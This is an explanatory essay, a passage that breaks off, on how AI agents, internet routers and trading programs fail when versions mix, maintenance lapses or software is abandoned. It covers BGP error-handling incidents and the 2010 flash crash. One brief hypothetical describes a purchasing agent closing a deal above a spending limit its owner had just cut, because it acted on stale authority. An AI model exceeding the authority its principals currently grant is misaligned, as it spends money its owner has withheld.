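# Version skew, maintenance drift and abandonment among interacting AI agents

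## How running software falls out of date, and how that causes failures between programs

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it plan, use tools and act over several steps. Many agents with different owners now run at the same time, and they are beginning to deal with one another. For example, a company's purchasing agent may exchange messages with a supplier's sales agent and a courier's booking agent during one order. Owners update their agents on different schedules, and some stop updating them altogether. Two agents can therefore stop working well together within a few months, even though each still does what its maker intended.

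Older kinds of software have the same problem. In 2012, staff at the American trading firm Knight Capital put new code on seven of eight servers, and the firm lost more than $400 million within an hour because of the eighth. *Software Aging*, by the computer scientist David Parnas (1994), gave an early general account of how programs become outdated. Parnas accepted that a correct program, as a mathematical object, stays correct, but argued that it can still age. His own first product, from 1960, would still do its job perfectly on the right machine, yet nobody would use it because users had come to expect more. He named two causes of aging: owners fail to modify a program as needs change, or people who do not understand its design modify it badly. Parnas was writing about a single product and its users, whereas an agent's surroundings consist largely of other programs, which also change.

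### An agent's parts and who changes them

A simple program may have one version number, but an AI agent has several parts, each with its own version. *Phronix* (2026), a paper on how agents learn, describes these parts: the model supplies capability, tools let the agent act, skills (written procedures for particular jobs) supply method, and memory carries notes between sessions. The harness, the software that runs the whole loop, controls how much of this the model sees at each step. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, uses "scaffold" for the software that connects the model to tools and memory. The harness and scaffold together make up the surrounding software.

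Different parties change these parts without consulting each other. The AI company that trained the model replaces it on its own schedule. The agent's owner writes the instructions, often in a plain text file. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), a test of agent skills, describes how the coding agent Claude Code loads a file named CLAUDE.md at the start of every session, while Codex and OpenCode load AGENTS.md. Claude Code also reloads notes that it wrote for itself, so part of its memory changes without any person editing it. Outside firms often run the tools. *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026) describes a live-streaming sales system whose developers version skills, prompts and tools separately from the model, so that they can add a skill without retraining anything. Two agents with the same model can therefore differ in everything else.

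Internal review catches only some of these changes. Most large organisations review changes to their own systems before allowing them, but a new release from a model provider changes nothing inside the organisation that uses it, so, as *Recursive Governance* (2026) points out, nothing triggers a review. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026) lists four things that can change under a working agent: the model, the description of a tool, the protocol that carries messages, and the skills. In its hypothetical example, an agent is instructed to answer in a fixed data format. A model upgrade slightly alters the style of the answers, and the program that reads them crashes repeatedly. The paper contrasts this with Intel's x86 instruction set, which has stayed compatible with older programs since 1978.

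### Version skew, maintenance drift and abandonment

Version skew occurs when programs that must work together are running different versions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, describes a coordinating agent that was built for version 2.1 of another agent's published description but encounters agents still running version 1.3. Maintenance drift is a growing mismatch between a running program and its surroundings, which happens when one changes and nobody adjusts the other. An abandoned agent can still run, or still holds access, but nobody maintains it.

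These often arrive together, but each can occur alone. Suppose a wholesaler runs ten identical copies of a sales agent.

- On Monday its engineers replace five of the copies with a new version and watch all ten closely. For an afternoon there is version skew, but every copy suits its surroundings and has a maintainer.
- The engineers finish the job, so all ten copies match. The government then raises the sales tax, and nobody edits the rate in the instructions. Now there is maintenance drift without skew: ten identical, supported agents quote the same wrong price.
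- Suppose instead that the tax stays put, all ten copies match, and the wholesaler dismisses the engineers and forgets the agents. They are abandoned from that day, although nothing yet separates them from their surroundings.

A dormant agent, one that is enabled but has not run for some stated period, is not necessarily abandoned. It may have an attentive owner who needs it once a year. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which designs institutions for an economy of agents, lists how to retire dormant agents among its unsolved problems, along with whether an agent remains the same party to a contract if its model changes partway through.

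### How often versions mix

Version skew can occur even when operators are careful. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a large fleet of machines cannot reliably switch versions at a single instant, because machines that may fail and can communicate only by passing messages cannot guarantee that they will agree on when to switch. The old and new versions therefore run side by side for a while.

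Groups of agents can often contain mixed versions even when most agents are up to date. Suppose 60 percent of agents run the newest version of some part, 25 percent run the one before it, and 15 percent run something older. The probability that two agents picked at random both run the newest version is 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36. The corresponding figures for the other versions are 0.0625 and 0.0225. The three add up to 0.445, so the two agents differ 55.5 percent of the time. In general, the probability of a mismatch is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares. For groups of five, fifth powers replace the squares, and the chance that all five match falls to just under 8 percent, so about 92 percent of such groups are mixed.

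That calculation covers a single part. If an agent had five parts, and the versions of each were spread in the same shares independently of the others, two random agents would match in all five only 1.7 percent of the time. The true figure is probably higher, since an owner who neglects one part may well neglect the rest. Agents also do not meet at random. Those from the same firm may share a version, and they may meet more often than agents from unrelated owners.

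The shares themselves change after each release. Let *a* be the share of agents that nobody maintains. Suppose each maintained agent has the same chance of updating on any given day, with an average wait of *T* days. Then the share still on the old version *t* days after a release is

a + (1 − a) exp(−t/T)

The second term shrinks towards zero as maintained agents update. The first never moves. With *T* at 30 days the figures are as follows.

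| Days after release | Old version, nobody abandoned | Old version, 10% abandoned | Random pairs that differ, 10% abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 30 | 37% | 43% | 49% |
| 90 | 5% | 14% | 25% |
| 180 | 0.2% | 10% | 18% |

At day 30, abandoned agents account for few of the old copies, because most are just slow to update. By day 180, abandoned agents make up 98 percent of the old copies, so waiting longer barely reduces the number. A group of ten agents then has about a 65 percent chance of including at least one abandoned agent. Frequent releases leave more agents out of date. If the supplier issues a new version every 30 days, the share of agents running the newest one never rises above 57 percent.

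The constant daily chance is a crude assumption, because automatic updates tend to move many copies at once, and a company that hosts a model can replace it for every customer in a day. An abandoned agent may therefore receive a new model while its instructions stay the same, so it keeps changing with nobody watching. The 10 percent figure is only an illustration, but measurements of running agents in 2026 provide firmer evidence.

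### Four routes from mismatch to failure

**Programs interpret the same message differently.** An interface defines what one program may send another and what each message means. Failures can occur when an update changes a message's meaning but not its form. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an agent changes a field in one service from seconds to milliseconds and updates that service's tests, which pass, but leaves the program that receives the field unchanged. The service now sends a 30-second wait as 30,000, which the receiver interprets as 30,000 seconds, or more than eight hours. Engineers call this an emergent failure, meaning one that arises from the interaction between parts and does not appear when each part is tested alone.

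Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, found the same thing in published software. They studied GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface through which AI agents reach outside tools. GitHub is a site where programmers store code. If a request to create a repository gives only a name, version 1.4 of the server makes the repository private, while version 1.3 makes it public. An agent that has read the version 1.4 description can therefore correctly leave out the privacy setting when it wants a private repository. Kim and Kang put two old and two new copies of the server behind a device that picked among them at random, and used a local recorder so that no real repositories were created. Whenever a request based on the new description reached an old copy, that copy turned it into a request for a public repository.

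**An actor works from stale information.** This may happen even when every message means what it should. Reid and colleagues describe a purchasing agent with permission to spend $20,000. During several days of negotiation its owner cuts the limit to $10,000, but the agent, which checked its authority only at the start, closes a deal above the new limit. An agent's stored notes on how to use a tool also become wrong when the tool's interface changes, and *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, says that developers rarely build in the checks that would catch this. *Memorix* (2026) reports that coding agents pass fewer tests when given documentation for the wrong version of a software library, and that they can write calls to functions that do not exist in the version they are using.

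A version check can block an outdated action and still leave the job undone. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) tested teams of agents in which a permission was reversed after one agent had proposed an action. Agents that reread the current policy supplied the permitted action in 120 of 120 trials. Teams that started from the outdated proposal supplied it in none, even when the system gave them one chance to write a new proposal.

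**Agents' reactions form a feedback loop.** The result of each reaction becomes input to the next, so a disturbance grows, fades or oscillates depending on how strong and how delayed the reactions are. Suppose two agents restock the same shelf overnight, and each orders 60 percent of the shortage it sees or sends back 60 percent of the surplus. The shelf has been short by 100 units for two days. If both agents read today's count, they overshoot by 20 units, then fall short by 4, and after five days the error is almost zero. If both read yesterday's count, they keep correcting errors they have already corrected, and after five days the shelf is short by 191 units. If one reads today's count and the other reads yesterday's, the shortage after five days is 23 units and the error is fading.

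The mixed pair thus does worse than two current agents and much better than two outdated ones. Some loops require a version mismatch. For example, if one version of an editing agent writes dates with the day first and another with the month first, each may keep correcting the other indefinitely, whereas two copies of the same version would leave the page alone. Other loops can occur without a mismatch. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* describes computing clusters that save their work and restart after a fault. The restarts add load, which makes further faults more likely, and those faults cause more restarts.

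**A neglected program can be taken over or triggered by accident.** An abandoned agent may keep its passwords, payment rights and network address. Nobody installs security fixes, so a known weakness stays open to anyone who finds it. Kim and Kang compared two releases of an MCP server for Git, a program that tracks changes to code. The older release mistakes a certain argument for a command option and creates a file, while the repaired release refused the same argument in all three runs. This is a silent change, meaning that the behaviour differs while the name and description stay the same, so a neighbouring agent could not tell from the description which release it was dealing with. Even without an attacker, an ordinary message can set off a forgotten function in an old program if newer programs reuse an old signal for a new purpose.

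### Why each case needs a comparison

Large systems normally run mixed versions, often without harm, so finding them after a failure is weak evidence that they caused it. In Kim and Kang's GitHub experiment, the same mixture of old and new copies was safe when requests included one extra word stating the privacy setting, because those requests stayed private on both.

A mix of models or versions can even protect against failures, because identical agents share blind spots and a flaw in one release affects everyone who has installed it. For this reason, Reid and colleagues suggest using different models where agents check one another's work. The protection is limited, though. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Two versions of one model may well share more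 errors than that.

Research on ordinary software offers a stricter category, the upgrade failure. Satarin (2022), in a talk on *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2021), defines it as a failure that occurs only during an upgrade and results from two versions interacting. A bug that exists only in the new version does not count. The definition implies a test in which the same task is run with every program on the old version, then with every program on the current one, then with a mixture. If only the mixture fails, the cause is version skew. If the old programs fail among themselves and the current ones do not, the cause is neglect. If identical, current, well-maintained programs also fail, the cause is the design, and better updating would not have prevented the failure. *SkillBuffBench* similarly compares harnesses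 only with the model held fixed.

Timing can make the cause of a failure harder to judge. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates the stage at which a failure becomes visible from the stage that made it possible. An agent may delete the wrong file today because someone gave it too much access a year ago, and an update last week may only have exposed the problem. For past accidents, usually nobody can run the three trials, so the judgment has to rest on logs, accident reports and any surviving evidence of how the same programs behaved when their versions matched.

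## Internet routers that read the same message differently, 1989 to 2025

Internet routing offers unusually good evidence of this kind because public archives keep many of the messages that routers send one another. The internet consists of thousands of separate networks owned by telephone companies, universities, cloud firms and others. Routers at the edge of each network use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which dates from 1989, to tell routers in neighbouring networks which internet addresses they can reach. No central computer decides how traffic crosses the networks. Network owners buy routers from competing manufacturers and update them when they like, so BGP has to work between different programs and between different versions of the same program.

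### How old routers carry new information

Two neighbouring routers keep a connection open, called a session. Each sends the other its routes and afterwards sends only changes. An update message names a block of addresses and attaches attributes that describe the route, such as a list of the networks it has already passed through.

Engineers keep inventing new attributes, so a router often receives one that its software does not recognise. *Grave flaws in BGP Error handling*, a 2023 blog post by the engineer Ben Cartwright-Cox (benjojo), explains that each attribute starts with a set of flags. If one flag marks the attribute as "transitive", a router that does not recognise the attribute copies it to its neighbours unchanged.

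Suppose networks A, B and C form a chain, and A and C install a feature that needs a new attribute. B's old router carries the attribute between them without using it, so A and C can start at once and B can update years later. BGP grew in this way. Each network has an identifying number, which was originally two bytes long and so had only 65,536 possible values. In *Notes from NANOG 89* (2023), a post on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific address registry, Geoff Huston recounts that when engineers moved to four-byte numbers, updated routers put the long numbers in a transitive attribute and old routers carried them. The whole internet didn't have to switch on a set date. Neighbouring routers can also declare which features they support when they open a session, as AI agents might, but these declarations don't cover routers further along the route.

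The trouble came from a second rule. From the first specification in 1989 to the 2006 version, BGP required a router to close the session if it found an error in an update. Closing the session discards every route learned over it, including the good ones, and traffic stops flowing that way until the session restarts, typically within seconds or minutes. The neighbour then sends the faulty route again and the session closes again. Huston points out that this continues until someone removes the route.

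If A attaches a malformed attribute that B does not recognise, B copies it unchecked to all its neighbours, which may do the same. Eventually a copy reaches a router that recognises the attribute, finds the error and closes its session with the neighbour that sent it, even though that neighbour only passed it on. By then there may be hundreds of copies, each of which could cause another session to close elsewhere.

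This long-distance damage occurs only when some routers recognise the attribute and others don't. If they all recognised it, A's immediate neighbours would cut A off and the problem would stop there. The attribute would spread everywhere without effect if none of them did.

### The 2010 experiment and the new error rules

In August 2010 RIPE NCC, the address registry for Europe and the Middle East, announced a route with an unusual transitive attribute as part of an experiment with researchers at Duke University. The attribute was 3,000 bytes long and valid, according to Erik Romijn of RIPE NCC. Some Cisco routers damaged it while copying it, and neighbouring routers detected the damage and closed their sessions with them. In *Experimental RIS Announcements* (2010), RIPE NCC wrote that the incident affected "a small, but significant percentage" of global traffic for about 30 minutes, and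 promised to announce such experiments in advance.

Cisco (2010) noted that the neighbouring routers had acted as the standard required, and that they might close sessions even if they ran another manufacturer's software. This implies that a network of only the affected Cisco routers could also have failed. A bug in one program therefore caused the failure, and matching versions would not have prevented it.

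Chen, Scudder and colleagues (2015), in *Revised Error Handling for BGP UPDATE Messages*, rewrote the rule that had multiplied the damage. Engineers know the document as RFC 7606, after its number in the series that contains internet standards. It keeps the session open where possible and removes only the routes in the faulty message. It ranks four responses, from the most drastic to the mildest:

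- close the session;
- ignore all further routes of one type, such as those for IPv6 (the newer, longer form of internet address), for the rest of the session;
- act as though the neighbour had withdrawn the routes in the message, which the document calls "treat-as-withdraw";
- delete the bad attribute and process the rest of the message, which is permitted only if the attribute has no effect on the choice of route.

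Treat-as-withdraw is the usual choice, rather than ignoring the faulty message, because routers send only changes. If a neighbour replaces a route and the replacement arrives damaged, a router that ignored the message would keep using the old route, which may no longer work.

Under RFC 7606, a router still closes the session if it cannot read which addresses a faulty message covers, because it cannot tell which routes to withdraw. Ten years later, *NLRI Error handling* (Decraene and Scudder, 2025) was still proposing changes for such errors. Withdrawing routes can also disrupt traffic, which may circle endlessly or disappear if one router inside a network drops a route and the others keep it. Chen and colleagues accepted this risk, expecting it to be rare and less harmful than closing sessions.

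### Attribute 28, June 2023

On 2 June 2023, some routes from Brazil began to carry attribute 28. The official registry listed this attribute as deprecated, and engineers were working on a successor. Most routers did not recognise it and passed it on, but Juniper routers with fairly recent software recognised it, treated it as an error and, by default, closed the session. Networks thousands of miles from Brazil lost connections, and Cartwright-Cox says the carrier COLT was badly hit.

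Aben (2023), in *Unknown Attribute 28*, searched RIPE NCC's public archive and found 417 updates that carried attribute 28, the first at 13:33 UTC and the last three hours later. They reached 82 of the 1,527 sessions through which the archive collects routes. In Aben's data, the updates came from two networks, each announcing one block of IPv6 addresses through the same provider, although most accounts blame a single small Brazilian network.

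The attribute may not have been malformed. Cartwright-Cox first described it as corrupt, then added a reader's correction that Juniper's support for it was unfinished. Aben also thought the Juniper software had flagged it wrongly. The attribute contained no data, and an engineer at one affected network reported an error about its length.

The failure occurred in newer software, which closed the sessions. Routers too old to recognise attribute 28 were safe and passed it on. Juniper had in effect combined support for a new attribute with outdated default error handling, which still followed the 2006 rule eight years after RFC 7606. RFC 7606 gave no specific instructions for attribute 28 because it left out attributes already marked as deprecated.

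The scale of the disruption is uncertain. A large content-delivery company told Aben that the event was "very visible", but he found no unusual pattern in the traffic graphs he checked. He also warned that the networks that volunteer data to the archive tend to be well run. The same bias would matter if similar public archives were used to monitor AI agents.

### Why the protection stayed uneven

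After the June incident, Cartwright-Cox wrote a program that put random data into random attributes and sent the results to one manufacturer's router at a time. Between the program and the router under test, he placed a router running BIRD, a free routing program. BIRD removed messages too malformed to be passed on, so any message that reached the tested router could have crossed the real internet. The tested router continually announced one test route, and if that route disappeared, he knew the session had closed.

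Huston's summary lists Cisco and Arista among the manufacturers whose routers showed no errors. Juniper and Nokia routers closed sessions unless the owner had turned on an error-tolerance setting. Two free programs, FRR and OpenBGPD, already followed RFC 7606, but in each, one attribute still closed the session. OpenBGPD's fault was in a recently added feature, and its developers fixed it quickly. An owner could therefore install every update and still be exposed, because the protection was off by default or a new feature had bypassed it.

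Two attributes caused routers from another manufacturer, Extreme Networks, to close sessions, and no setting prevented this. The company refused to treat the behaviour as a flaw. It replied that it had never claimed to support RFC 7606, that its routers did what the 2006 standard required, and that customers who had not asked for the newer behaviour had made that choice knowingly. It said it would consider adding support for RFC 7606 in future. Cartwright-Cox wrote "I cannot overstate how much I disagree" and published the whole correspondence.

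Extreme was right about the text of the older standard, and a manufacturer that documents what its product does gives customers something to rely on. But the argument depends on buyers comparing lists of supported standards and knowing what a missing entry means. It also leaves out the owners of neighbouring routers, which have to find new routes when a router closes a session, even though those owners had no part in choosing that router.

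The public record also made the disagreement harder to see. *Multiple BGP implementations are vulnerable to improperly formatted BGP updates* (2023), a notice from CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of software flaws, listed Extreme as "Not Affected" based on the company's own statement. In the same notice, Juniper urged its customers to turn on error tolerance immediately and called this best practice, although its routers came with the setting off. Cartwright-Cox found it more effective to contact the manufacturers' customers himself, and several large carriers changed their settings as a result.

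Huston pointed out that no organization tested routers against the standards. He doubted that manufacturers would solve this voluntarily and suggested that regulators set minimum levels of quality. The freedom to update at any time had helped new features spread, but it also meant that manufacturers never had to adopt a safety rule.

### A corrupt message passes through Juniper routers, May 2025

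The next large incident involved routers that did have some of the new protection. Just after 07:00 UTC on 20 May 2025, an update containing an attribute called Prefix-SID began to spread. Networks use this attribute to steer traffic internally, and it should rarely appear on the open internet. In this update, the attribute's contents were all zeros. In *BGP handling bug causes widespread internet routing instability* (benjojo, 2025), Cartwright-Cox concluded that a carrier in the middle of the route had probably added the attribute, perhaps because someone had configured an external session as an internal one.

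Cisco and Nokia routers with the newer error handling filtered out the corrupt attribute. Juniper routers kept their own sessions open but passed it on, and Arista routers that received it closed their sessions. Many large carriers use Juniper equipment, so a company with an Arista router could lose its link to the wider internet, probably for up to ten minutes.

Internet exchanges spread the message further. An exchange is a site where many networks connect, and it often runs a route server, which collects each member's routes and sends them to the others. Many route servers run BIRD, which did not support Prefix-SID and so forwarded it like any other unrecognised attribute. The carrier Hutchison, one of the two most likely sources of the message, was connected to many exchanges.

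Cartwright-Cox estimated that the incident affected about 100 networks by looking for those whose routes suddenly changed far more than their size would explain. His monitoring service, bgp.tools, normally receives 20,000 to 30,000 messages a second. During the incident the rate rose to well over 150,000, because every closed session makes other routers withdraw and replace routes.

Operators compared logs the same day in the mailing-list thread *BGP malformed update/attribute list* (Simon, 2025). One had lost 11 of 12 IPv4 sessions with upstream carriers at two sites in Virginia. Another saw trouble on Arista switches running software version 4.29.7. Version 4.29.8 had changed how the switches handled certain malformed attributes, but nobody in the thread could confirm that the change would have helped with this one. If it would have, slow updating caused some of the damage.

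The mix of manufacturers mattered more clearly. A network of only tolerant Juniper routers would have passed the attribute around without closing a session, while one of only the affected Arista routers would have cut off the source at the first step. Juniper's error tolerance protected the router that had it but exposed the next router to the faulty message. Juniper's documentation says that the feature does not examine every part of a message, and Cartwright-Cox called it a curious decision to forward a faulty message to neighbours who are often paying customers. The 2023 tests had found no fault in Arista's routers, but random tests cover only a small part of what a router may receive.

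### Old software on both sides, October 2025

On 7 October 2025, sessions between routers failed at several internet exchanges in the United States. The update that caused the failures was 171 bytes long but contained an attribute, number 35, with a declared length of 1,024 bytes. Epstein (2025), who directs exchanges in Florida and Atlanta, told members that the failed sessions all seemed to involve Juniper routers. The sessions became stable once operators filtered out the route.

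Switching on error tolerance did not reliably keep sessions open. Hoyos (2025) reported on the Midwest Internet Cooperative Exchange mailing list that his Juniper router had closed a session even though the setting was on. An engineer at the University of Wisconsin found the same, but another Wisconsin network with the setting on had no trouble. Cisco routers at the exchange logged the error, treated the route as withdrawn and kept their sessions open. The problem came back about two weeks later, and again on 24 October.

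This time outdated software was the main cause. The exchange's route servers ran BIRD 2.0.8, the version that came with their 2022 operating system, and passed the bad attribute on. Other operators reported that version 2.17.1 stopped it. Juniper told the Wisconsin engineer which releases of its router software now followed RFC 7606 fully, so newer versions were available for both the router that forwarded the message and the router that closed the session. The available evidence suggests that current software would have handled the message.

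The people involved were attentive, though, and had reasons to delay upgrading. The exchange's management software did not yet support BIRD 3. The Wisconsin engineer had not installed a corrected Juniper release because the one he had chosen contained a different known bug. He had other routes for his traffic, so waiting caused him little trouble.

In January 2026, the US National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2025-60011 Detail* described a Juniper flaw that was essentially the same as the Cisco bug of 2010. Juniper routers wrongly altered a transitive attribute before passing it on, so neighbours would probably close their sessions. The flaw affected several of the newer releases that Juniper had listed as fully compliant in October.

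### The argument over Postel's rule

These incidents revived an old argument about how a program should treat unexpected input. In 1980 Jon Postel wrote in the specification of the Internet Protocol that a program should be conservative in what it sends and liberal in what it accepts. His reason was that people might interpret the specification differently however explicit he tried to make it.

Many engineers credit the rule with the internet's success. A specification is never perfect, and designers learn more from a flawed protocol in use than from a perfect one on paper. If early programs had rejected every message that differed slightly from what their programmers expected, few could have communicated. Tolerance also keeps services running while someone finds and fixes a fault.

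*Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023), also known as RFC 9413, argues against accepting faulty messages. If one program makes a small mistake and others accept it, its developers never hear about the mistake, so it stays. Anyone who writes a new program must then accept it too, and eventually the mistake becomes part of the protocol. Thomson and Schinazi give an example from TLS, the encryption used by secure websites. Some servers dropped a connection if the client's opening message ended with an empty optional field. These servers were so common that client developers had to make sure a non-empty field always came last.

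They see two stable outcomes. If most programs are strict, a faulty new program fails at once and its developers repair it. If most are tolerant, new programs have to tolerate the same faults, and the protocol becomes harder to change. They recommend that developers keep revising the specification and the programs, report errors clearly, and sometimes exclude programs whose owners will not update them.

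BGP does not fit neatly on either side. It has a written rule for copying unrecognised transitive attributes, and Thomson and Schinazi distinguish following such a rule from guessing at unexpected input. The copying therefore differs from Postel's rule, though it may look similar. They treat RFC 7606 as a good example because it states exactly what a router must do with each kind of error. They say many routers had never obeyed the older instruction to close the session.

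Strict error handling works only if whoever made the mistake finds out about it. The 2006 rule for BGP was very strict, but it alerted the wrong people. It closed the session with the last router to forward the message, which may be many networks away from the source and may be unable to check the attribute. Treat-as-withdraw works better because it rejects the faulty route, keeps the others and records the whole message so that an engineer can trace it.

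Thomson and Schinazi say their advice to keep maintaining everything does not apply where nobody can update the software, which limits its use for abandoned programs. The Internet Architecture Board, the committee that published the document, recorded "broad but not unanimous approval" because some engineers doubted how widely the advice applied. In a comment on APNIC's *Is 'Postel's law' causing protocol 'ossification'?* (2025), Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, said the mismatch between Juniper and Arista had an obvious fix, but that changing every part of the internet becomes harder as it grows.

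### Three up-to-date routers that never agree

Routers can also fail when every message is valid and they all run the same up-to-date software. In *An Analysis of BGP Convergence Properties* (1999), Griffin and Wilfong showed how the way BGP chooses routes can cause such failures. In their simplified model, a router chooses the route its owner has given the highest preference. If several routes tie, it chooses the shortest of them, and it settles any remaining tie by the neighbour's number.

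In one example of the kind called BAD GADGET, networks A, B and C each have a direct link to the same destination. But A prefers to go through B, B through C, and C through A, perhaps because those links are cheaper. Each accepts its neighbour's route only if the neighbour goes direct. All three start with their direct routes, and A is the first to switch to its preferred one.

| Step | A's route | B's route | C's route | What happens next |
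|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | through B | direct | direct | B switches to its preferred route through C |
| 2 | through B | through C | direct | B no longer goes direct, so A returns to its direct route |
| 3 | direct | through C | direct | C switches to its preferred route through A |
| 4 | direct | through C | through A | C no longer goes direct, so B returns to its direct route |
| 5 | direct | direct | through A | A switches to its preferred route through B |
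| 6 | through B | direct | through A | A no longer goes direct, so C returns to its direct route |

After step 6 the networks are back at step 1, and the cycle repeats forever. No other arrangement would be stable either. A network stays on its direct route only when its preferred neighbour does not go direct, and it can go through that neighbour only when the neighbour does. Each network must therefore do the opposite of its preferred neighbour, which is possible in a ring of two or four networks but not three.

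Updating the routers would not help, because all three already follow the standard exactly. The system would settle if the owners always used the shortest route, but they have good commercial reasons for their preferences. Problems are hard to detect in advance. Networks often keep their preferences private, and Griffin and Wilfong proved that deciding whether a set of preferences has a stable outcome is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case. A system that has worked for years may also start to cycle when a single link fails.

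In 1999, Griffin and Wilfong knew of no real case in which conflicting preferences kept routes changing, so this remains weaker evidence than the incidents above that such failures matter in practice. They also warned that a real case would be hard to identify. An engineer at one of the networks can't tell whether routes are changing because of conflicting preferences or a broken network card. Operators can make routers wait before accepting a route that keeps changing, but this only slows the cycle down.

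## Trading programs: the 2010 flash crash and Knight Capital's forgotten code

Trading programs can form the same kind of cycle as the three routers, but they react within milliseconds and each reaction moves money. Two American accidents, often mentioned together as failures of automated trading, had different causes. On 6 May 2010, prices across the US stock market collapsed and recovered in about 36 minutes while the programs involved did roughly what their owners had set them to do. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because one of its servers still held code the firm had stopped using nine years earlier.

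### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

The standard account of the flash crash is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures trading, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, wrote it together and released their final findings that September.

At 2:32 pm New York time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Prices were already unusually volatile that day, and buyers were growing scarce.

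The company used a program set to sell 9 percent of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or how long the sale would take. Rules like this are based on the assumption that heavy trading means plenty of buyers, so a seller can safely speed up.

At first the program found enough buyers. Some were fast traders, firms whose programs buy and sell all day and hold very little. Others bought E-minis while simultaneously selling the matching shares, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market. In 13 minutes the program sold about 35,000 contracts and the E-mini fell 5.1 percent. By 2:45:28 the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day.

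At that second, an automatic safeguard called Stop Logic halted trading for five seconds at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where E-minis trade. Many investors leave "stop" orders, which sell if the price falls to a chosen level, and each such sale can push the price down to the next investor's level. Stop Logic halts trading when a chain of these orders would move the price too far, which for the E-mini meant six index points, or roughly half a percent. During the halt, traders could still enter, change and cancel orders. The exchange then reopened with an auction, as it does at the start of each trading day. Prices steadied at once and rose 6.4 percent over the next 23 minutes.

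The halt covered only the futures market. Some individual shares kept falling after the E-mini began to recover, partly because small investors' stop orders were still triggering sales when there were few buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60 percent above or below their 2:40 levels.

### How the program's own sales made it sell faster

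Volume per minute during the crash was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day. A fast trader that bought a contract from the sell program usually resold it soon, often to another fast trader. Each resale counted as volume, although nobody new wanted to keep the contract. The sell program responded to the higher volume by selling more.

A simplified model shows how much this could matter. Let *b* be the number of contracts that the market would trade each minute without the program, and let *m* be the number of times each contract changes hands after the program puts it on the market, counting the first sale. If the program sells *s* contracts a minute, total volume is b + ms. The program aims for 9 percent of that, so

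s = 0.09(b + ms), which gives s = 0.09b / (1 − 0.09m)

If each contract changes hands five times, the program's selling rate settles at 0.16*b*. At ten times, it settles at 0.9*b*, more than five times as fast. Above about 11 times, the rate never settles, because each minute's sales create enough volume to make the program sell even more in the next. The table assumes that *b* is 10,000 contracts a minute.

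| Times each contract changes hands | Sold in minute 5 | Sold in minute 13 | Eventual rate per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 989 | 989 | 989 |
| 5 | 1,606 | 1,636 | 1,636 |
| 10 | 3,686 | 6,712 | 9,000 |
| 12 | 5,280 | 19,346 | no limit |

The eightfold rise in volume gives a rough ceiling for *m*. If the program's sales had caused the whole rise, each contract would have changed hands about 9.7 times, which is close to the dangerous range. The true figure was probably lower, because many other people were also trading more than usual that afternoon.

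CME Group, which owns the exchange, argued soon afterwards that its markets had worked properly. It reported that 5.7 million E-mini contracts changed hands that day, about 1.6 million of them between 2 pm and 3 pm, so the 75,000-contract order was less than 5 percent of that hour's volume. Like the sell program's rule, this comparison is weak because volume includes every resale, while the order's effect depended on how many contracts traders were willing to hold.

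### What the fast traders did and did not cause

In *The Flash Crash* (*Journal of Finance*, 2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues measured that willingness directly. They used confidential exchange records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, covering more than 15,000 accounts. From the first three days, they identified accounts that traded often but held only small positions. They called the 16 busiest "High Frequency Traders" and the rest of this group "Market Makers".

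Those 16 accounts did about 34 percent of the trading on the three calm days and 29 percent on the day of the crash. Yet they never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them. They and the market makers together never held more than 6,000, less than a tenth of what the mutual fund company wanted to sell. Both groups bought as prices fell. Shortly before the five-second halt, the fast traders sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively, and the price dropped sharply again.

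Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether fast traders and market makers behaved differently while prices were falling on 6 May. For each group, they compared each second's change in holdings with price changes in that second and the 20 before it, using the calm days to establish the usual pattern. The market makers' pattern changed during the fall, but the fast traders' pattern showed no statistically significant change.

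That usual pattern could still make a fall worse. On calm days, fast traders accounted for about 34 percent of the selling that accepted other traders' offers to buy, but 55 percent in the last 100 contracts before the price dropped a step. They were good at selling at the better price before slower traders could. This costs other traders a little on a normal day, and it makes prices fall faster when almost everyone is selling.

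In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that fast traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding to trade immediately, ahead of others. The published version notes that holdings and prices affect each other and draws no conclusions about cause. It also cites a dispute over the sell program. The data firm Nanex argued that the program never sent orders that would execute at once, while the economists Menkveld and Yueshen found that half its orders were of that kind. The reasonable conclusion is that fast traders did not start the crash but probably deepened it.

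None of this is evidence about software versions, because the sell program followed its settings, the fast traders behaved as they had all week, and fresh, identical copies of the same programs would have done the same. The 9 percent rule may have drifted out of date, since volume had become a poor guide to the number of real buyers once 16 accounts made up a third of it. But that would be a design flaw rather than drift unless the rule had once worked better, and the trading records cannot show whether it had.

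### Trading halts and price bands

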